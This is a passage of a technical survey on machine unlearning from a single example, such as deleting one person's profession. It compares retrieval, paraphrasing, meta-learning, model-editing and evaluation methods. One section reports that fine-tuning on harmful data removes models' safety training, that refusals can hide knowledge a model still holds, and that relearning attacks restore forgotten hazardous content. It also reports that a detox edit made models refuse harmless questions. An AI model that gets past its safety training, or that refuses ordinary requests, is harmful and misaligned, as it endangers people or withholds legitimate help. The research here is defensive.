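The unlearning method mattered even more. Jha and colleagues ran SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on the same forget sets. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a frozen copy whose logit for each original token has been lowered. Each cell shows the reduction for requested works, the reduction for works to keep, and the change on general tests, averaged over three of the smaller models.

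| Source of forget text | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | 10.5 / 18.7 / −0.2 | 98.2 / 83.5 / −1.3 | 32.8 / 35.5 / −12.7 |
| BM25, later training data | 6.8 / 20.1 / −0.6 | 92.9 / 86.5 / −5.3 | 37.4 / 48.2 / −20.5 |
| Infini-gram, later training data | 7.9 / 20.6 / −0.4 | 84.5 / 79.0 / −2.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 / −17.6 |
| The works' own passages | 100 / 84.9 / −5.1 | 100 / 84.1 / +0.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 / −5.9 |

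With UNDIAL, the retrieved text was good enough to suppress nearly everything requested. SimNPO may have done so little because it ran for one epoch with the forget loss weighted at an eighth of the retain loss, whereas UNDIAL ran for two epochs with equal weights.

None of these combinations suppressed the requested works while leaving most of the others intact. Jha and colleagues suggest that the text supporting one work overlaps with the text supporting others. The retain set is another likely cause. It consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages, so it had no lyrics or novels to limit how far the forgetting spread.

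A request for one song would probably do much less. With 128 passages and the batch size of 32 that Jha and colleagues used, an epoch would have about four updates. When they doubled the request to 100 works, the reduction for Llama-3.1-8B with SimNPO and BM25 on later training data rose from 17 to 39 percent, which also suggests that small requests get too little training.

Searching is even harder for a private fact. "Maya Taylor" has only 11 characters, so Infini-gram, which requires a match of at least 20, would miss a staff page that shares only her name with the example. But "is a lawyer in Dubai" has exactly 20, so the search could return sentences about other people. BM25 keeps the top 100 segments for each request, so if only three mention her, the other 97 would be about other Taylors, other lawyers or Dubai.

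### Paraphrasing one fact

A language model can write new forget text without access to the training data. Before a model unlearns a statement, Xu and colleagues ask it to rephrase the statement from another perspective or in another style while keeping its meaning. They vary the sampling randomness and stop when new texts hardly change the average distance between the texts' embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. On *TOFU*, this often happened within one round of one paraphrase per question, so further paraphrases of Maya Taylor's answer would probably add little.

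With the paraphrases added to the 40-question *TOFU* task, forget quality rose from 0.01 to 0.14 for gradient ascent and from 0.27 to 0.33 for NPO, while utility fell by 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. These gains are modest, and extra training steps may explain some of the improvement, because one round of paraphrasing also doubles the number of forget examples. OBLIVIATE, an unlearning method from the same research group, had the largest gain, from 0.08 to 0.92. With 400 questions, its forget quality rose only from 0.81 to 0.82.

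A paraphrase usually keeps the direction of a fact, such as from the person to the profession. To produce reversed questions, a program can break the fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Maya Taylor, profession, lawyer), and then ask for the subject or the object. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write forget questions whose answer is always the person's name, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?"

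### Starting from a name

A person who finds one fact about herself in a chatbot may want the model to forget others that she hasn't seen. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether forgetting spreads to such facts. The model had learned ten facts about each of 20 invented authors, and the researchers applied gradient ascent to five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answers for those five facts fell from nearly 1 to 0.31. It fell to 0.62 for the other five facts and almost as far, to 0.66, for facts about unrelated authors.

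Kim and colleagues prompt the model for all the information it can give about a name. They use GPT-4o to split the model's claims into separate facts and turn them into questions, and they use follow-up prompts to get details such as the year of a book. They then sample several answers to each question and discard those that contradict one another too often.

Li and colleagues' method, MAGE, also starts from a name. It asks the model about the person ten times, keeps the people, places and works that recur in at least 20 or 30 percent of the replies, and asks further questions about those. It also writes retain questions about related people. In the 40-question *TOFU* task, NPO with MAGE's questions reduced the overlap with the original answers from 0.95 to 0.25, while *TOFU*'s own questions reduced it to 0.03. MAGE's questions missed some attributes of the author whose profile Li and colleagues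 examined, including the parents' jobs.

For eight famous people, NPO with MAGE's questions reduced a score for revealing facts about the person from 0.68 to 0.33, but the score for related knowledge also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40. With other unlearning methods, MAGE's retain questions protected related knowledge only slightly better than Wikipedia text did.

These methods can also produce facts that the model never learned. Kim and colleagues found that such facts made up 91 percent of a *TOFU* forget set written by simple recall and 54 percent of the set from their own method. In a controlled experiment, they added five such facts per author to the forget set. The additions barely changed the final probability of the answers targeted for forgetting (0.29), but the probability of answers about unrelated authors fell to 0.41 instead of 0.66. This fits the factor 1 − p, which makes gradient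 ascent produce larger updates for these unlikely answers than for memorized ones.

Li and colleagues found almost the opposite. The results of gradient ascent hardly changed when they varied the share of correct statements in MAGE's forget sets from zero to 100 percent. The two findings may be compatible because MAGE applies the forget loss only to the answer, which is the target's name. Training on a question with a false detail therefore still makes the name less likely, whereas training on a false answer about Maya Taylor's profession, such as "dentist" or "pilot", would make that false answer less likely.

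### Writing a textbook about a topic

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates a forget set for a whole field from just the field's name. GPT-4o-mini lists ten subfields, then writes 20 points on each subfield for each of four audiences, from elementary school to PhD level. It expands each of the 800 points into five short chapters, and the 20,000 longest sentences form the forget set.

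They compared this textbook with WMDP's expert-selected biosecurity articles, existing text filtered by GPT-4o-mini, and key facts listed by the same model. The table shows percent accuracy on four-option biosecurity questions after RMU.

| Forget set | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.5 | 71.0 |
| Expert-selected articles | 30.9 | 27.8 |
| Synthetic textbook | 30.9 | 49.2 |
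| Filtered text | 31.7 | 56.7 |
| Listed facts | 45.7 | 71.2 |

The textbook matched the experts' articles on Mistral but not on Llama. Variety seemed to help on some topics. When Zhu and colleagues generated chapters without the intermediate steps, a combined score for forgetting and general ability fell from 17.8 to 14.2 for biosecurity and from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter, but only from 17.3 to 16.9 for cybersecurity.

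They also report that the synthetic Harry Potter text worked better than excerpts from the novels. With RMU on Llama, the synthetic text reduced accuracy on questions about the books from 76 to 26 percent and left arithmetic accuracy almost intact. The excerpts reduced accuracy on the book questions only to 37 percent and cut arithmetic accuracy from 75 to 21 percent. The overall advantage is less certain because in two of the six comparisons, the two forget sets have identical reported accuracies but different combined scores.

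Xu and colleagues argue that the model being unlearned should write its own forget text. If gradients change smoothly as the text changes, the error in the forget gradient is at most

L × W

where L measures how fast the gradient can change and W is the distance between the generated texts and the real ones. They assume that W is smaller for the model's own text and conclude that its gradient is more accurate. But a lower limit on the possible error does not guarantee a smaller error. Zhu and colleagues' experiments were mixed: Mistral's own textbooks worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, while Llama's biosecurity textbook worked less well on Llama.

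A textbook is a poor model for Maya Taylor's request because her profession doesn't divide into ten subfields. A generator asked to find them would probably write about legal practice in Dubai rather than about her.

### Incomplete and rewritten text

Unlearning doesn't seem to need exact wording, so generated text may be useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, tested this by altering WMDP's biosecurity articles. RMU reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 64 to 32 percent with the original articles, to 34 percent when they hid 30 percent of the tokens, and to 31 percent when a language model rewrote the articles. Accuracy also fell to 31 percent when they added a weak watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies machine-written text. NPO was similarly robust to these changes. Forgetting weakened when they hid more than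 about 30 percent of the tokens or used a watermark strong enough to garble the text.

Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning follows meaning more than wording. Their evidence doesn't separate the two, because the rewritten article they analyze as an example keeps 94.5 percent of the important words. RMU also worked about as well on those words alone, and the resulting models often produced strings of symbols. The models trained on altered text shared more than 93 percent of their errors with the model trained on the original articles. But each model gets about two-thirds of the questions wrong, so independent errors would already overlap by about two-thirds, which makes the 93 percent figure less striking.

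A six-word answer is too short to repeat its important terms the way long articles do. Hiding 30 percent of the words in "She is a lawyer in Dubai" would remove about two, and if one were "lawyer", the example would no longer contain her profession.

### What Maya Taylor's example could become

A generator, or a person, could turn the original question into the following set.

| Question | Answer | Set | Failure it addresses |
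|---|---|---|---|
| What is Maya Taylor's profession? | Lawyer | forget | The fact survives rewording |
| What does Maya Taylor do? | She is an attorney in Dubai | forget | Probability moves to a synonym |
| Maya Taylor practices ___ in Dubai | law | forget | The model completes a text with the fact |
| Which lawyers work in Dubai? | Maya Taylor | forget | A reversed question reveals her name |
| What did Maya Taylor study? | Law | forget | Someone infers her profession from another fact |
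| What does a lawyer do? | Advises and represents clients | retain | The model forgets the profession |
| Which country is Dubai in? | The United Arab Emirates | retain | The model forgets the city |
| What did Elizabeth Taylor do? | She was an actress | retain | The model forgets people with a similar name |
| How old is Maya Taylor? | 32 | her choice | The model forgets too much or too little about her |

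The reversed question and the retain questions are probably the most useful additions, given how much SUITE's varied questions helped. The question about her studies is riskier. The original example doesn't contain the answer, so a generator would have to guess it, and gradient ascent on a wrong guess would damage the model without protecting her. Even a correct guess would extend the request to her education, which she may not have intended.

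The experiments on generated text did not start from a single fact. Kim et al. and Li et al. removed some famous people one at a time, but they aimed to remove everything about each person.

### Missing information

Generating questions about a fact does not reveal unknown copies of it in the training data, such as a staff page that the model may still be able to complete. Someone with access to that data could find the page by searching, but only with a query that matches it.

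For record removal, Radić and colleagues' lower bound also still holds when the model itself generates the extra forget text. If two datasets have produced the same model, that model generates the same text for both, or samples it from the same distribution, so the text cannot help an algorithm tell the datasets apart. Retrieved training data could help, and so could an outside model that happened to have learned the missing facts.

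More forget text also doesn't show what the request covers. If Maya Taylor has published legal articles under her own name, a generator asked for everything about her would include them, even though she may want readers to find them.

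## Using earlier training to act on one example

A company can also prepare before any deletion request arrives. It picks a person whose data the model has learned, pretends she has asked to be forgotten, tries an unlearning step based on one example, and checks the result against the rest of her data. After many rehearsals, the company may have a procedure that needs only one example when a real request comes. This is a form of meta-learning, in which training improves a learning procedure.

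### Forgetting a person from one photograph

De Min, Mancini and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to photographs in *Unlearning Personal Data from a Single Image*. In their task, One-Shot Unlearning of Personal Identities (1-SHUI), a company trains a model to predict facial attributes or age groups, then discards the training photos. Someone who wants to be forgotten later sends one new photo of herself, and the algorithm has to undo the influence of all her training photos without access to them or to anyone else's.

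The task is a kind of record removal, since the model never names anyone. *Single Image Unlearning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses the other goal, content removal. The method fine-tunes a multimodal language model, which processes images and text, on one image so that the model stops recognizing a chosen concept.

De Min and colleagues' method, MetaUnlearn, replaces the usual forget loss with a small neural network, h. For each submitted photo, h receives the model's output and internal features, the correct labels and a code for the person, and it returns a single number. Unlearning consists of one gradient step that lowers this number:

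θ_u = θ − η ∇h(f_θ(S))

Here S is the set of submitted photos, one per person, and f_θ is the model.

The company has to train h while it still has the training data. It draws a group of people at random, takes one photo of each as S and applies the step. It then computes the altered model's loss on the group's training photos, L_f(θ_u), and on photos of people outside the training data, L_v(θ_u). It adjusts h to reduce

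(L_f(θ_u) − L_v(θ_u))² + (L_f(θ_u) − L_v(θ))²

before discarding the altered model and drawing the next group. The first term makes the forgotten photos look like unseen ones. Used alone, it ruined the model, because h could satisfy it by making the model bad at both kinds of photo. The second term prevents this by using the original model's loss on unseen photos as a fixed target. The final version also weights each loss by the model's inaccuracy on the same photos.

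The rehearsals include everyone in the training data, so h has already been trained on the people who later ask to be forgotten. The experiments therefore show that h can work from a new photo of someone in the rehearsals, but they don't test it on anyone who wasn't. Because h was trained on the discarded photos, a strict deletion request might also cover h itself.

De Min and colleagues tested MetaUnlearn against three methods that also use only the submitted photos. JiT and PGU update the model by gradient steps, and SSD shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget examples. The table shows the results when one person asks to be forgotten. Each cell gives three percentages: accuracy on that person's training photos, a score for how closely the model matches a retrained one, and the success rate of an attack that guesses which photos were in the training data. The match score is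 the product of how close the two models' accuracies are on retained, forgotten and unseen people. An attack rate of 0.01 is no better than chance.

| Method | CelebA-HQ (about 5 photos per person) | CelebA (about 20 photos per person) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.9 / 95.8 / 0.01 | 83.5 / 96.6 / 5.26 |
| Retrained | 87.2 / not given | 80.2 / not given |
| JiT | 91.1 / 95.6 / 0.14 | 82.5 / 97.6 / 5.26 |
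| PGU | 89.9 / 96.8 / 0.01 | 83.4 / 96.8 / 0.26 |
| SSD | 70.8 / 15.2 / 0.05 | 56.1 / 12.1 / 0.01 |
| MetaUnlearn | 88.2 / 97.4 / 0.01 | 83.5 / 96.7 / 0.01 |

These tests leave little room for improvement, because a model that has forgotten nothing scores about 96. MetaUnlearn's lead over PGU on CelebA-HQ is smaller than the variation between runs. On CelebA, MetaUnlearn left accuracy on the person's photos unchanged. Its clearest success is lowering the attack rate from 5.26 to 0.01 percent, but 5.26 percent could be one detected photo out of 19, so a single photo may account for the whole drop.

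A third dataset, MUFAC, contains family photos of people at different ages and is more informative because retraining makes a large difference there. With five people to forget, retraining reduced the model's accuracy on their photos from 99.3 to 70.0 percent. MetaUnlearn reduced it only to 98.5 percent, while Bad Teacher, which has access to the full training data, reduced it to 67.3 percent. With ten people, MetaUnlearn reduced it from 99.7 to 91.8 percent, still far above the retrained model's 76.8 percent, and accuracy on unseen people fell by three points.

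De Min and colleagues blame the age gaps between photos of the same person. In a separate analysis, they found that unlearning was less complete when the submitted photo differed more from the person's training photos in the model's internal features. The model's accuracy also fell more for people who resembled the forgotten ones than for others.

Later methods build more of the preparation into the model. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data split but gives the model an external memory with one entry per person. To forget a person, the method deletes their entry and adjusts the model using their one available photo and the retain data. This was up to 55 times faster than retraining, not counting the preparation. But it drops 1-SHUI's condition that no training data remain, and deleting an entry does not remove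 what the model's own weights have learned about the person. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that stores what it memorizes about each example outside its weights, under a separate key. Deleting the key removes the example without a weight update.

In *Learning to Unlearn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the parameters a model would have if it were retrained without some of its records. The network's inputs are the model's original parameters and summaries of the data. To create training examples, they repeatedly train a model on a small sample of the data, then retrain it without some of the records. They tested the method by removing one random record at a time. They designed it for models with few parameters and large training sets because the network must output every parameter of the new model.

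### Planting a code for each class

In *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code*, Yamashita, Yamada and Shibata (2023) prepare an image classifier to forget any one of its classes. During training, they replace 10 to 30 percent of the images with mnemonic codes, which are fixed patterns of random noise. Each class has one code, which has the same label as the images it replaces.

To forget a class, the method computes the squared gradient of the loss on the class's code with respect to each parameter, which measures how sensitive the class is to that parameter. It divides this by the average for the other classes' codes and shifts each parameter in proportion to the ratio. Because the squared gradient doesn't give the direction of the shift, the method tries both adding and subtracting the shifts and keeps the better model.

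On four image datasets, the model misclassified every test image from the forgotten class, while its accuracy on the other classes was between 79 and 96 percent. One code also gave a better estimate of the sensitivities than 1,000 real images did. Yamashita and colleagues say this is because a code appears in training far more often than any single image.

A company can add the codes to an existing model by fine-tuning. For a ResNet-18 classifier with 1,000 classes, this took about 15 minutes and lowered accuracy on the classes being kept from 69.8 to 67.5 percent. Removing one class then took nine seconds, but removing several was difficult.

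The developers of a face-recognition system with one class per person could assign everyone a code in advance. But a language model has no class for a fact such as Maya Taylor's profession, so its developers would have to guess which facts might later need a code.

### Learning how to edit a fact

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, a method that trains an editor for language models. Ordinary fine-tuning on one corrected answer tends to overfit, so the correction may not carry over to other wordings, and unrelated answers may change. MEND's editor turns the fine-tuning gradient from that one example into an update meant to avoid both problems.

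A full gradient would be too large for the editor to process. But for one token and one weight matrix, it is always a product of two vectors, δuᵀ, where u is the matrix's input (the key, in the terms of closed-form editing) and δ is the gradient of the loss at its output. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the editor therefore has to transform only 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. It produces new vectors, δ̃ and ũ, and the edit is

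W ← W − α δ̃ũᵀ

summed over the tokens, with a learned step size α.

In each practice edit, the editor receives one question with its new answer. The training loss then measures how the edited model responds to a reworded version of the question and to an unrelated input. Over many edits, the editor learns which changes to the gradient help a correction apply to new wordings without affecting unrelated inputs. A single gradient ascent step on Maya Taylor's answer doesn't use any such training.

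For GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, MEND's edits succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for fine-tuning, and damaged other predictions less. For an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, the rates were closer, at 89 and 87 percent. The T5 test used real paraphrases, but the "reworded" inputs in the GPT-J test were the same passages with the beginning cut off, so that test is weak evidence about rewording. Edits could also change answers that should have stayed the same. After Mitchell and colleagues corrected a small T5 model's answer about the president of Mexico, it gave the same name for the vice president.

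MEND has had several successors:

- *PropMEND* (2025) trains the editor so that a new fact also carries over to related questions.
- MALMEN, from *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023), handles thousands of facts at once. MEND's success rate on a small model had fallen from 98 percent with one edit to 67 percent with 125 simultaneous edits.
- *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) trains editors for long series of edits. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) had pointed out that MEND and MALMEN depend on the weights they were trained on, and that MEND gets worse as the model moves away from them.
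- *UnHype* (2026) comes closest to unlearning. It trains a network on many concepts to generate the update that removes a given concept from an image generator, and to generate almost no update for concepts that should stay.

Mitchell and colleagues tested only edits that installed new answers. An editor for deletion would need training on deletions, preferably with reversed and indirect questions like those in SUITE.

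### When the model already knows how to refuse

Some behavior needs no practice beforehand because the model has already learned it. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents DINM, which uses one harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer. DINM compares the model's internal states for the two answers and picks the layer where they differ most. It then fine-tunes one matrix in that layer for a few steps to make the safe answer more likely, using a general question with its usual answer to limit side effects. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) explains that ROME and similar editors don't suit this task because they need a clear subject to locate the edit, and harmful prompts often lack one.

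DINM raised the average rate of safe responses to new kinds of harmful prompt from 43.5 to 86.7 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3 to 96.8 percent for Mistral-7B. But it also adds an instruction to every prompt, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. The table separates the effect of this instruction from that of the rest of DINM on the hardest test, where both the harmful question and the trick used to get an answer are new.

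| Version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 48.7% |
| Added instruction only | 55.3% | 74.8% |
| Edit only | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Both | 77.5% | 93.6% |

The instruction alone, which changes no weights, helped more than the edit alone. The edit also made models repeat themselves often and sometimes refuse harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court.

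Wang and colleagues suggest that one example is enough because DINM partly erases a "toxic region" that contributes to many kinds of harmful answer. They call this explanation hypothetical, and their measure of toxicity in that region fell by only 2.7 percent. The refusals of harmless questions suggest a simpler explanation, that the edit mainly made the model more likely to open with an apology, as all the safe answers in their dataset do.

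In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models whose safety training had been undone by further fine-tuning. They trained each damaged model for ten epochs on a single refusal of a question about bypassing security checks. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests when the damage came from 100 harmful questions and answers.

| Model | Original | Damaged | Repaired |
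|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Skills the models had gained from ordinary fine-tuning, such as solving math problems, hardly changed. GPT-4.1 also recovered fully from milder damage, but that test used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many.

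Zhang, He and colleagues chose the single example from 256 candidates, using a search that favored those that would make the model behave like the original on harmful prompts and like the fine-tuned version on ordinary tasks. The choice affected the results, though less than one might expect. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, general refusals cut compliance from 95.2 percent to almost zero, while refusals about specific kinds of harm left it between 0.6 and 16.4 percent.

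Zhang, He and colleagues argue that training on one refusal carries over to other requests because refusals of different harmful requests change the model in much the same way. In each weight matrix, about 20 directions contain 86 to 95 percent of the squared size of the gradient from one refusal. These directions overlap strongly with those from the whole set of refusals and run nearly opposite to the harmful gradients. The overlap is more relevant than the small number of directions, which is weak evidence because MEND's decomposition implies that any short example's gradient has at most one direction per token. They also prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, that the number of training steps need not grow with the size of the model, but this concerns how fast the model learns the one refusal and doesn't explain why it carries over to other requests.

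### Why this does not carry over to a private fact

A safety-trained model can already tell many harmful requests from harmless ones, and it has a stock refusal for the harmful ones. One example only has to strengthen the connection between those requests and the refusal. The model has no such existing category for Maya Taylor's request. Training it to refuse a question about her could affect only that wording, or it could make the model refuse questions about other people too.

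The damaged models also show that a model can refuse to give an answer it hasn't forgotten. A hundred harmful answers are unlikely to have taught Llama-3.1 how to answer nearly all the other harmful requests in the test. Most of the answers were presumably in its weights already, hidden by its refusals. A model that refuses questions about Maya Taylor could likewise still have her profession in its weights. The same concern applies to STAMP, which steers the model toward its refusal activations.

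### What a provider would need

| Method | Needed before it can act on one example | Would a provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| MetaUnlearn | Training photos sorted by person, and a loss trained on them | Only if it prepares before discarding the photos |
| Mnemonic code | A list of classes and a code for each | Yes for a classifier, but not for arbitrary facts |
| MEND | Many practice edits with rewordings, and an editor for that particular model | Yes, if it has access to the weights and can generate the edits |
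| DINM | Safe and unsafe answers to a harmful prompt, and a model that can be steered toward safe answers | Usually |
| *Safety at One Shot* | The original safe model, candidate refusals, and harmful and ordinary data for choosing among them | Usually, if it did the safety training |

For Maya Taylor, the most promising preparation is probably to train an editor like MEND's to delete facts about other people. A provider could first teach the model about invented people, as *TOFU* does. Each training round would delete one fact using one question, then test the model on reworded and reversed questions about that fact and on other facts about the same person. The editor would still have to work on a real person whose data the model learned in a different way.

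## Testing a single deletion, and many in a row

A provider that has tried to delete Maya Taylor's profession from a model still has to check whether it succeeded. Most standard scores average over many forget examples. With only one example, some become very coarse and others stop working.

### Scores that need many examples

When a test has only one question, as in Rachapudi and colleagues' single-example test, accuracy is either 0 or 1, and a model that scores 0 can still reveal the answer. Suppose that unlearning lowers the probability of the correct answer, "lawyer", from 0.99 to 0.45 and raises that of "baker" to 0.50. The model now scores 0 if it always picks the most likely word, but if it samples its words, it still answers "lawyer" almost half the time.

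*TOFU*'s forget quality fails differently, because with one question every model gets a perfect score. For each forget question, *TOFU* calculates a ratio that compares the model's probabilities for wrong answers with its probability for a reworded correct answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a retrained model. The test statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative shares:

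D = max |F_u(x) − F_r(x)|

Here F_u(x) is the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at or below x, and F_r(x) is the same share for the retrained model. With one question, each model has a single ratio, so its share jumps from 0 to 1 at that value. Between the two ratios, one share is 1 and the other is 0, so D is 1 however close the ratios are. The p-value is the probability of a D at least this large if both ratios came from the same distribution, which is also 1. Forget quality is this p-value, so even the original model would score 1.

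With n questions, the clearest possible result is that all of one model's ratios lie below all of the other's. If the distributions are the same, this happens in 2 out of C(2n, n) equally likely orderings, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.33 with two questions, 0.10 with three and 0.03 with four, so the test needs at least four questions to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

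### Comparing one record with retraining

Evaluators often test record removal with membership inference, which tries to work out from a model's behavior whether its training data included a record. Results in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) show that a test that treats all records alike can be misleading. The researchers measured how well the probabilities of a text's least likely tokens separate forget texts from retained ones, on a scale where 50 percent means no separation. The original model scored 71 percent. After 100 deletion requests, carried out by gradient ascent at a high learning rate, and then some further training, it scored 75 percent, although its accuracy on the forget texts was only 2 percent.

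A stronger approach is to build a separate test for each record. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that the usual shared tests had overstated the privacy of unlearning methods, and that some records were much more exposed than others. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also recommends testing records individually, because good average results can hide leaks.

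This test takes a lot of computation. Training runs differ by chance, so comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model is not enough. Suppose an evaluator trains 100 models with the record and unlearns it from each, then trains 100 without it. At best, some rule flags every model in the first group and none in the second. With 95 percent confidence for each rate, the rule's true rate is then at least 97 percent for unlearned models and at most 3 percent for retrained ones. If δ is zero, the probability requirement for unlearning implies that ε is at least ln(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5. So even perfect separation of 200 models cannot refute a claim that ε is 4. With ten models in each group, it could refute only claims that ε is below about 1.

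According to *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025), some of the strongest tests require training new models for every record, which defeats the purpose of unlearning if checking a deletion takes more computation than retraining. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) avoids the extra models by looking for statistical dependence within a group of forgotten records, so its method doesn't suit a request to delete just one.

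### Measuring what a stranger could learn

Content removal is easier to test because it doesn't require a match with a retrained model. The most direct measure is the probability of the full answer, which an evaluator can calculate from the token probabilities without sampling any replies. If this probability is p, the chance that the answer appears at least once in k independent replies is

1 − (1 − p)^k

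If p is 1 percent, a single reply will probably look safe, but the chance that at least one of 100 replies is unsafe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. That chance stays below 5 percent only if p is below about 0.05 percent.

A reply can reveal the fact without giving the full answer, as "She practices law" does, so an evaluator also has to sample replies and judge what they reveal. If none of 100 replies reveals her profession, the true rate could still be 3 percent, and at that rate another 100 replies would have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it at least once. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 percent takes about 6,000 replies with no leak.

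These figures suit an address or a phone number better than a common profession. A model trained without Maya Taylor's name might still output "lawyer" 3 percent of the time, which would tell a stranger nothing about her. The evaluator therefore needs a comparison model that never learned the fact.

Averaging over rewordings can also hide a leak. Suppose 19 questions each reveal her profession 0.01 percent of the time and a twentieth reveals it 20 percent of the time. The average is only about 1 percent. The highest rate for any single question is a better measure, and SUITE uses it. However, this rate tends to rise as evaluators add questions, so a fair comparison of methods needs a fixed list.

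Deleting one fact gives only one observation of how well the method works, however thorough these checks are. If a method fails with probability f, the chance that n independent deletions all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for f gives the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with no observed failures.

| Independent deletions, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
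|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

STAMP succeeded on one question, but a method that usually fails could do the same. Jang and colleagues' 15 successful single-passage runs are better evidence, though the runs may not be fully independent because they used three closely related models. Tests on twenty facts about one author, or on twenty rewordings of one fact, would be closer to one observation than to twenty.

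### Forgotten content that returns

A deletion that passes every test can still fail later, because providers and users often train models further. Xu, Yue and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove a set of paper abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on these texts fell from 79 percent to between 58 and 65 percent, depending on the learning rate. After brief further training on the same texts, accuracy largely recovered for most of the methods tested. This is weak evidence that the models had retained the knowledge, since training on the texts would teach them to any model.

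Relearning tests are more informative when the retraining data leaves out the forgotten answers. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used RMU to lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 28.7 percent. They then trained the model further on other material from the forget set, chosen to share as little information as possible with the test questions, and accuracy rose to 54.6 percent.

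Further training on even harmless data can restore forgotten content, and similar wording seems to matter more than a shared topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten *TOFU* authors, then trained it further on one of two kinds of question. One kind included the forgotten authors' names but asked for other information about them. The other asked for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first kind did not restore the forgotten names, while the second restored them within a few updates.

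Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed stock phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the names themselves. Further training on similar sentences restored the phrases, and the names with them. In Maya Taylor's case, training on questions about other people's jobs might restore "She is a" and then "lawyer". When Yoon and colleagues varied the wording of the forget questions before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 steps, and the model's average score on retained questions was 0.31 instead of 0.16. They measured similarity by counting character edits, so their results concern shared wording more than grammar.

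Two studies looked inside the models for an explanation. At each layer, a model represents a token as a vector of activations, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these vectors vary most. Xiao and colleagues found that gradient ascent mainly changed the few dominant directions, and that further training often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes. Changes in minor directions were more durable. In their simplified model, the share of a change that T steps of further training reverse is roughly

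1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. If cT is 1, further training reverses 95 percent of the change in a direction with a variance of 3, but only 3 percent in a direction with a variance of 0.03.

Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, therefore aims the forget loss at the minor directions. Adding it to RMU alone hardly helped: accuracy returned to 53.9 percent instead of 54.6. MCU worked better when combined with an earlier method that removes dominant directions from the gradient. The best combination limited accuracy after further training to 31.6 percent, compared with 37.2 percent without MCU.

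Xu, Yue and colleagues measured how far a model's average activations moved along the two main directions. After 100 requests at a low learning rate, Yi-6B's activations had moved about 10 units. Further training brought them back to within about 2 units of where they started, and the model's accuracy recovered too. At ten times that learning rate, the activations moved 133 units and remained 105 units away after further training, and accuracy did not recover. This suggests that unlearning at a low learning rate mostly disrupts the output and leaves the internal representation nearly intact. The scale differs between models, however. Qwen3-14B recovered from a shift of 40 units, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not recover from a shift of 34.

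None of these durability experiments tested the deletion of a single short fact. The effect of stock phrases might be weaker with one example, because the forget set wouldn't repeat them. MCU would be hard to apply to Maya Taylor's question and answer, which contain only about a dozen tokens. PCA could find at most about a dozen directions among thousands, with no long tail of minor ones.

### How separate deletions add up

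In a series of deletions, each update starts from a model that earlier updates have changed. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, show that the dot product that predicts how a small step affects other prompts also predicts how a later request affects earlier deletions. Depending on the sign of the dot product, a later request may partly restore Maya Taylor's profession or suppress it further, with additional damage to the rest of the model.

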